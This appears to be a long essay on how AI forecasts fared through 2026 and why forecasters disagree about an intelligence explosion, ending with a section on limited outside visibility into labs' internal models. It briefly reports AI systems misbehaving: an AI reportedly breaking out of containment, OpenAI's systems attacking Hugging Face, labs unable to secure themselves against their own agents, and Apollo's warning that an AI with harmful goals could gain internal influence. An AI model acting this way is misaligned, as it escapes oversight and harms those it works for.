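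The survey's own starting figures partly explain two large misses. It gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, but a US government test had already found 45%. Its revenue figure used OpenAI's numbers from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold. The more optimistic respondents tripled the old figure, and tripling the correct one would still have given only $19 billion.

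Some answers also depended on who graded the question. The survey's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate a model as a high risk for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes.

A strong result one year did not guarantee a good forecast the next. Ajeya Cotra, the author of the biological anchors report, came third in the 2025 survey. On January 14, 2026, she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between about 15 and 40 hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). By November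 the best models had reached horizons of about 40 hours on METR's newer and more open-ended tasks, which is at the top of her first range and well below her revised guess. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that she overcorrected.

### Todd's scorecard

The writer Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and later published a comparison of his forecasts with the results. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025 seven months before Todd made his forecast, so later information did not make the LEAP forecast better.

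He forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. On a benchmark where scores are doubling, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a two-point gain and keeps predicting two more points will fall further behind with every doubling.

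METR's 80% time horizon also grew faster than the panel expected. Most forecasters predicted that it would reach three hours by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it did so in April. Answering a new question that spring, LEAP's experts did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, though that is only 1.4 doublings from three hours.

Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP and employment by late 2026, and so far it has had little. We can't tell from this who is right about when AGI will arrive, because those who expected it soon and those who expected it much later mostly made the same prediction.

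### Three decades early in mathematics

The forecasts were furthest off about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026 that AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and was also found with AI.

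| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance that AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% chance of the same by about 2054 |
| LEAP's median expert, 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 that AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially helps |
| Todd | 7% chance by December 2027 |
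| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models solves a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025 |

The first figure comes from VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the second from the survey described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the third from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The researchers' predicted date was four years later in the 2024 survey than in the 2023 survey, although AI had improved in the meantime. In December 2024, that date was thirty years away, which matches Platt's Law. McLau's prediction was also wrong, but by less than a year.

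Two predictions about AI in mathematics were better guides. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and predicted that they would do the same at proving theorems by 2030. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, listeners took this for a joke because it extrapolated from two data points, but it now looks conservative. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that there would be world-class AI mathematicians within a year. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called this "pure fantasy."

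A warning also came in May 2026, when AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician said they would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", and predicted that progress would not level off soon. Four months later, that prediction had proved correct.

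Todd suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. In mathematics, the gap lasted months rather than decades. A computer can check a proof, so developers can reward a model for finding one. The gap may be longer in fields where answers are harder to check.

### Company leaders' deadlines

Most of the dated public claims in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection, predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The collection rates the first claim as mostly false and the second as false "in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines is not a fair measure. Musk then said that AI smarter than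 any human at anything might arrive in 2025 and certainly would in 2026. With less than a month of 2026 left, Epoch AI has found in tests of real work that even the best models fall short of what it expects of an employee.

Some people at AI companies did better. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, predicted in 2025 that models could work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's 50% horizon passed eight hours in February. Skeptics also had successes. Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a list of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025.

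Todd concludes that forecasters expected too little, but the forecasters in this collection mostly expected too much. The difference comes largely from who was forecasting. A panel collects answers from all its members, including those who expect nothing to happen. People who volunteer a public deadline usually do so because they expect something dramatic, and company leaders also have investors to impress. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise in six months arrives in six to 18 months. The rule fits recent benchmark progress, but what Musk predicted for 2025 has already taken longer.

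### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it describes the world every few months and includes many numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared it with events by calculating a pace for each prediction:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time it really took

If real companies take 12 months to reach a revenue level that the scenario reaches in nine, they are moving at 75% of the scenario's pace. In February 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

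The overall figure depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging the categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75% and their median was 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, which had stayed mostly on pace. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace of a typical path from their model, but 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

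Graders can disagree even about a prediction on a single benchmark. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Its authors used Claude Opus 4.1's score of 74.5% and called progress surprisingly slow. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, called the prediction remarkably close. It gave Opus 4.1's score as 80% and also cited 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The higher scores probably came from letting the model make several attempts.

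The scenario was right that AI would transform coding in early 2026, and too cautious about revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It also put the leading Chinese company about six months behind, and the authors now estimate a gap of at least four months. Several other predictions failed:

- China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort by August 2026, as it does in the scenario.
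- The authors expected the leading US company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In February 2026 they put the real lead at no more than two months.
- Public concern about AI barely moved in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They called this their largest error, though they suspect the survey was a poor measure.
- The scenario's leading company could protect itself against organized criminals and disgruntled employees. The authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI can, because neither is secure against its own AI agents.

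In August the authors also thought that AI was helping researchers much less than the scenario had supposed, but that judgment soon looked doubtful. The scenario has AI speeding up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. In November the group used METR's study of Anthropic to calculate that AI was already speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold, which corresponds to roughly a twofold speed-up in software research under Redwood Research's formula. If METR is right about how much of the acceleration AI caused, this measure, one of those furthest behind the scenario in August, caught up within three months.

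Kokotajlo also uses the pace of real progress relative to the scenario to forecast. The scenario reaches an Automated Coder about 20 months after publication, so at 75% of its pace the real one would take about 27 months and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. This assumes a constant pace, but progress in the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027, when AI takes over research. Progress at three quarters of the scenario's pace before that point is weak evidence that the acceleration will happen at all.

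Two earlier scenarios have also held up fairly well. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Astral Codex Ten judged it almost entirely right, although that review appeared alongside *AI 2027*, which the reviewer had helped write. The scenario predicted some advances too late. For example, AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) found that three of the essay's eight major predictions were on track and that one, that openly released models would fade, was clearly wrong. It could not yet grade the other four.

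### Intervals that are too narrow

Forecasters also misjudge how much they know. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, such as what share of human participants the best AI would beat in a major programming contest. He asked them to answer with a range that they were 90% sure would contain the correct value.

Carlini (2025) could show that the readers were overconfident without waiting for the answers. The true answer should fall inside 90% of their ranges. Suppose half of the readers say 50% to 70% and the other half say 80% to 95%. At least half will then be wrong, whatever the answer is. In the real responses to the programming question, no possible result fell inside more than half of the ranges. Any reader could have avoided being wrong by answering 0% to 100%. Carlini saw the same overconfidence across the survey, among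 people who expected AGI soon and people who thought AI was a fad.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. An expert with no special reason to trust their own view over their colleagues' should count both. Doing so doubles the variance, which suggests a rough correction of making the expert's range about 1.4 times as wide (the square root of 2).

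Combining forecasts has a similar effect, because confident forecasts that disagree partly cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But combining forecasts can't correct an error that most people share, such as the belief that AI was decades away from solving a famous mathematical problem.

### How far to trust a good record

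The 2022 tournament shows how easily a few results can make one group look much better than another. Experts gave the Olympiad gold 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and also gave higher probabilities to the three benchmark results. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI, but this assumes the results were independent, and all four depended on language models improving faster than expected. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

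The same problem affects the scorecards from 2025 and 2026. Revenue, programming tests and time horizons all rose with the same few models, so a forecaster who guessed right about those models would look skilled on a dozen questions. Todd, Cotra and *AI 2027* also graded their own forecasts and chose which ones to discuss. Their admissions of serious mistakes make their accounts more credible but do not replace independent grading on questions fixed in advance.

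Accuracy over a year or two also doesn't show whose long-term view is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about the risk of human extinction. Two people can correctly forecast the same benchmark result and still disagree about whether a model that passes the benchmark could run a laboratory.

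Recent AI forecasts were too slow, but moving every forecast earlier would also be a mistake. The large underestimates were mostly of revenue and of performance on tasks that a computer can score. By contrast, researchers in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and none could when Alexander checked in 2023. Extending the recent trend has been hard to beat for predicting benchmark scores one to three years ahead, but the arrival of superintelligence has no past trend to extend.

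No scorecard has yet tested a forecast of AGI or superintelligence that allowed for decades of uncertainty. The tournament's next questions will be resolved in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

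## Why forecasters still disagree

Forecasters who have read the same studies give dates for superintelligence that are more than a decade apart, and nothing that has happened so far can show who is right. Most expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they disagree about how widely the improvement will spread and what might hold it back.

### Where they stand in late 2026

On November 27, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel (2026), they differed mainly on the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%.

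Paul Christiano's forecast is close to Kokotajlo's. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year, Patel himself would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects it by 2030.

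Tadepalli and Naam are more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In *Cold Takes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Valentine (2026) takes a position in between.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows development |
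| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Valentine | TED-AI | About 20% by the end of 2027, and probably by late 2029 |
| Erdil | The same explosion as Kokotajlo | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
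| Tadepalli | TED-AI | Unlikely by the end of 2027 |
| Naam | An explosion to superintelligence | Not soon, on current evidence |

Some of these forecasts are closer than they look. If Christiano's one-in-three chance stayed the same for a second year, the chance over two years would be 1 − (2/3)², or 56%, about the same as Kokotajlo's. Patel introduced the debate by saying that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but Kokotajlo claimed only that companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research that year, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

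Even the gap between Kokotajlo's 50% and Erdil's 20% is modest. Their odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, so a single piece of evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming than if it is not would move Erdil to Kokotajlo's position. The gap is also too small for 2029 to settle the argument. Someone who starts out trusting the two men equally should place 71% of their trust in Kokotajlo if the explosion comes in time, and 38% if it does not.

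Erdil has changed his forecast too. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does to arrive around 2045.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that the resulting feedback will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. A person can believe the first without the second, or the first two without the third.

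### From checkable tasks to everything else

Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. AI had gone from school problems to famous unsolved ones because a computer could check its answers, and he concluded that AI would make similar progress in AI research. Results there can also be measured, for example by how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, so an AI could try thousands of ideas and keep whatever improved the score.

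Cindy Wu objects that before AI can improve itself, somebody has to define the score it should improve. She argues that most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague aim such as "good judgment" into something a model can improve at without gaming it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good learning methods are general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to translate text, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

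The transformer is strong evidence that a method can spread well beyond the problem that inspired it, but weaker evidence that a score will identify the right method. Patel's best example of a checkable measure is how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's models recently began to improve much faster on that measure, but broader capability indexes showed no matching acceleration. An AI that worked only to raise the prediction score might have made less progress than it appeared to.

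Patel also accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He says of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." His argument, however, depends on today's models becoming excellent at AI research, after which their successors would learn the rest. The failures in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method are therefore stronger evidence against his argument than poor video editing is.

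### From AI research to superintelligence

Tadepalli points out that people with late forecasts usually dispute what would happen after an AI company automated its research, because they think progress would then have to wait for data from fields outside AI. He finds it plausible that tasks with no clear right answer will hold AI back, but says he hasn't studied the question enough to take a firm position.

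Kokotajlo expects such limits to "melt away" once research speeds up. Today's models need far more examples than a person does to learn a skill. Automated researchers could work on that weakness directly and produce an AI that learns quickly from any kind of experience. People show that such learning is possible. A person might take ten years to become an expert tax lawyer. If 3,650 copies of an AI that learned equally quickly could pool what they learned, they would gain ten years of experience in a day.

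But nobody knows how to build a learner that good, or whether existing computers are enough to find out how. Erdil's doubts start with this uncertainty. He thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that better software alone could drive progress through many orders of magnitude before it stalled, if computing power and real-world data stayed roughly fixed.

Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. This supports Tadepalli less than it seems to, because most of the gains came from better ways to filter text and generate synthetic examples. AI researchers do that work without expertise in any other field, so an automated researcher could do it too.

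The study is a good answer for well-documented subjects, but filtering can't recover what nobody recorded, such as how an experienced manager decides that a project is in trouble. A clinical trial also takes as long as the disease takes to respond, no matter how clever the person reading the results is. Christiano doesn't think these gaps would keep people safe. He argues that an AI trained entirely inside a data center could still have the mix of abilities needed to outcompete humans.

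### Computing power, chips and electricity

Erdil describes the explosion he doubts as something like ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the normal speed. Redwood Research's formula for algorithmic progress gives a rough estimate of how much AI help that would take. The table assumes that the exponents for labor and compute always add to 1, and it applies the formula far beyond the range anyone has tested.

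| Labor exponent | Labor speed-up needed with no extra experimental compute | With ten times the experimental compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 22,000× | 100× |
| 0.55 (Redwood's central value) | 230× | 35× |
| 0.7 | 72× | 27× |

Without more compute, whether an explosion follows soon after AI takes over research depends almost entirely on an exponent that nobody has measured well. Forecasters can reasonably expect an explosion if they favor a value of 0.7, or think it impossible if they favor 0.3. With ten times the compute, the speed-ups required under these two values are much closer together, so the supply of chips matters a great deal to anyone unsure of the exponent.

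In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2026) draws on his experience of making hardware to argue that its supply can't grow as fast as software. A factory takes three months to make a chip, a boat from China takes three weeks and wouldn't go faster with more intelligence, and some of the parts arrive broken. This is a good argument that new computing power won't appear overnight, but an intelligence explosion driven by software would begin on the chips that companies already have.

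*Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026) discusses a forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from it than other buyers do and can outbid them. It also includes a forecast that total investment in AI infrastructure will exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. But a company with a tenth of the world's compute can expand its compute at most tenfold by outbidding rivals, and after that it has to wait for new chips and the power to run them.

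Naam makes the broadest case that the loop is too weak. He argues that each improvement is harder to find than the last, that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. His September essay also reported no sign of acceleration. METR's November assessment of Anthropic seriously weakened that claim, unless extra experimental compute explains most of what METR found. The assessment doesn't refute his other arguments, because a loop can speed up progress for a while without being strong enough to sustain itself. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

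### How long adoption takes

Economists mostly disagree about what happens after capable AI arrives. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research, surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents estimated the chances of three levels of AI ability in 2030, then forecast the US economy under each. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

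The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet the median forecast for annual economic growth was only 2.5%, about half a percentage point above the usual medium-term projections. Even in the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of only 3.5%, which would double the economy every 20 years instead of every 28 years at 2.5%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half the drop.

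The paper then used a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in people's forecasts among its possible sources. In an invented example, two economists, Rosa and Karl, both expect 2% growth without rapid AI.

| What they disagree about | Rosa | Karl | Gap in expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI, if both expect it to bring 4% growth | 20% | 40% | 0.4 points |
| Growth under rapid AI, if both give it a 30% chance | 3% | 10% | 2.1 points |

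Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI would improve. Experts also disagreed more within groups, such as AI company employees and economists, than between them.

Kokotajlo and Erdil were forecasting when the technology would arrive, while the survey measured disagreement about its effects, so the result does not show that they disagree mainly about economics. The scenarios also specify AI's abilities only for 2030, but the long-run forecasts are for 2050. If Karl expects superintelligence in 2035 and Rosa doesn't expect it at all, they could both expect "rapid" progress by 2030 and still forecast very different growth. The decomposition would count that as a disagreement about economic effects, although it is about AI progress after 2030.

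Economists who expect modest growth cite the decades earlier technologies took to spread, an aging population, infrastructure shortages and government responses. Daron Acemoglu, whose view Karger and colleagues describe as the most skeptical, expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. In 2024 Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor. Erdil can therefore predict a late date for full automation and still expect enormous changes afterward.

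The argument for faster adoption is that AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the installation itself. AI companies' revenue has grown quickly enough to make this plausible for software. The argument is less convincing for hospitals, factories and courts, where a regulator or a cautious manager may have to approve each change.

### Whether anyone will slow it down

Christiano wants the AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can. Kokotajlo also wants a substantial slowdown, while Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause.

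Political interest has grown. Thompson (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that dozens of politicians in several countries called for new safety rules in September after an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears of out-of-control AI. These calls are only weak evidence that governments will impose effective rules, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead, and a country may fear the same. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty may be necessary. Nobody in these debates offers a well-supported probability of a slowdown, so the early forecasts are best read as estimates of what is technically possible.

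### What 2027 could show

Erdil ended the debate with two predictions for 2027. He expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the main online store for computer games, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at about human speed. The robot prediction is ambitious for someone with a late forecast. In Karger and colleagues' "moderate" scenario, robots wash dishes as fast as people do by 2030, about three years after Erdil expects something similar.

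If both predictions come true, that will be little reason to favor his view over Kokotajlo's, because Kokotajlo expects even more. Failure would be more informative, because it would suggest that both men had overestimated AI. It also matters how long a model has to play the games before it beats them. Mastering each one after a few hours would be good evidence that AI was learning as efficiently as people do, but needing thousands of hours would not.

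In August 2026 Elon Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) notes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk made a similar prediction for 2025. Marcus has twice offered him a million-dollar bet and received no reply. The deadline for Marcus's own list of ten difficult challenges, which he discussed with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, is also the end of 2027.

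The observations below would be more useful than a single date because each tests one of the premises.

| Question | Reason to move to earlier dates | Reason to move to later dates | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does skill spread beyond checkable tasks? | AI invents a training method as good as a human one it has never seen | AI keeps solving open math problems but still falls short on ordinary office work | End of 2027 |
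| Does automated AI research lead to superintelligence? | Models improve in law and management as fast as in code, without new data from those fields | AI takes over AI research, but most gains stay in code and math | Within a year of a SAR |
| Does compute limit the loop? | Anthropic keeps up its faster pace with little growth in experimental compute | Its progress falls back to the old rate when compute growth slows | End of 2027 |
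| Is adoption slow? | US growth stays above 4% for two years without a recession to recover from | AI reaches the "rapid" scenario, but growth stays near 2.5% | Early 2030s |
| Will anyone slow development? | The year passes with promises but no binding limits | Major developers accept limits that outsiders can check | End of 2027 |

Outsiders could apply the compute test only if Anthropic published figures that it now keeps private.

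### Herding, interests and one-way updates

Forecasters also influence one another. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026. Within two weeks, the AI Futures Project, Patel and Christiano had all said that superintelligence might be very near. Patel's essay cites METR's report and acknowledges help with the writing and research from Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues also relied heavily on METR's report, so their agreement with Patel adds little to what METR had already found.

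It is sensible to adopt good evidence from others, and a shared view is not necessarily wrong. Williams notes that believers in imminent superintelligence include AI pioneers and forecasters with impressive records. But people surrounded by one view may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Almost every AI safety discussion that Smith encounters in San Francisco centers on an intelligence explosion, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Valentine describes the opposite problem on LessWrong, where people post when they have something new to say and stay silent when they agree, so a reader may see more disagreement than the members really have.

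Forecasters' dates don't always match their financial interests. Company leaders can attract investors by promising superintelligence soon, but Erdil works for a leading AI company and has one of the latest dates. Kokotajlo and Christiano want to slow the companies down, which would cost them money. Campaigners for a pause also have a reason to favor early dates, which make their case more urgent, and well-known skeptics have reputations to protect. Company employees also know things that outsiders don't. Todd found that company leaders' recent forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, so dismissing them as salesmanship would have been a mistake.

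Tadepalli complains more specifically that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric". He thinks people react much more strongly to signs of fast progress than to signs of slow progress. METR's report, for example, led some readers to say they felt physically ill.

The best-known forecasters have a reasonable defense, since they have published evidence for later dates as well as earlier ones. Kokotajlo's group moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and subtitled its April post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress had fallen behind *AI 2027*. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) acknowledges that AI had not reached an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, although he had found good arguments that it might. The wider public may still have shared the alarming posts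 and ignored the reassuring ones.

Others see the opposite bias. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical computer science colleagues would have said it was time to panic if AI broke out of containment and solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Both have now happened, and he accuses skeptics of naming a new feat that would change their minds. Mowshowitz thinks much of November's alarm came from people "fixing their failure to update previously". On that account, people who jump to much earlier dates are correcting for having been too slow, rather than overreacting.

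Forecasters could check themselves for either bias by recording their probabilities every month. A forecaster with consistent beliefs can't expect their probability to rise or fall on average. If there is a 10% chance each month of news that would raise their probability of superintelligence before 2029 by 18 percentage points, they should lower it by 2 points in each month without such news. A forecaster who reacts correctly to the news but forgets to subtract the 2 points in quiet months will drift toward early dates.

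## Why outsiders cannot see the strongest systems

Forecasters can only update on information that becomes public. Developers use their strongest models privately before releasing them, publish only selected results, and limit by contract what outside evaluators may reveal. By the time the public learns how capable a model is, its developer may already be using a better one.

### What outsiders miss before a release

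Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public announcement, and the company keeps some models internal for much longer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an unreleased system that the company's August 2026 report calls Model 2. On a test of whether AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anyone who saw only the two Mythos scores would have seen no sign of this improvement. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be too specialized to sell, too dangerous to release, or too useful to rivals.

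That report covered events only up to July 15, so it was about a month out of date when it appeared. If progress is now twice as fast, a one-month delay leaves out as much progress as a two-month delay used to.

Companies also choose which internal events to make public. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures, so the company paused access and built new tests. Without this disclosure, outsiders would probably not have heard about the failures or the pause.

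OpenAI has said that "the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company has published useful figures on research automation and text prediction, but it still decides what to measure and when to publish.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, warned in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company could automate its research with internal models while the public saw nothing unusual. An AI with harmful goals might then gain influence inside the company, or a small group of people might gain enormous power.

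Testing a model just before release comes too late to prevent problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. That problem arose long before there was a finished model to test.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. The assessment drew on much more than tests of a finished model. Anthropic showed METR its unreleased models' benchmark scores, shared internal data on training, and let it question researchers who understood the figures. METR also used the date on which each model became available to most employees, which Brinsa explains let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

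On October 15, during the assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. It compared them to government examiners who work inside a bank. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyze data.

METR still could not see everything. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It worked from the company's records and interviews with staff.

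Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

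The table shows where the gaps are, but not whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would have been especially valuable. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Forecasters need that analysis to judge whether faster research will continue or soon run short of computing power.

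Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and except where the report said otherwise, they removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report examined whether AI agents might act against the companies using them. Rivals would be much keener to know how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, which was the subject of the autumn study.

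A company can also reach a sound conclusion without publishing enough evidence to support it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on five passages missing from the public version and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

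### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public August report described a speed-up, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Brinsa also quotes the private version as saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close and uncertain that guess was. A company might have a central estimate of 1.95 and see a 45% chance that the true figure is above 2. It could truthfully say "not yet by a factor of 2", but readers would not realize that the odds were nearly even. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

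The missing detail mattered to forecasters. That same month, the AI Futures Model treated even a 1.7-fold speed-up by November as very unlikely. Anthropic may have been measuring something slightly different, but an estimate just below 2 would have given the modelers a good reason to reconsider. They changed their forecast dates only after METR published its assessment in November.

### Would the details help rivals?

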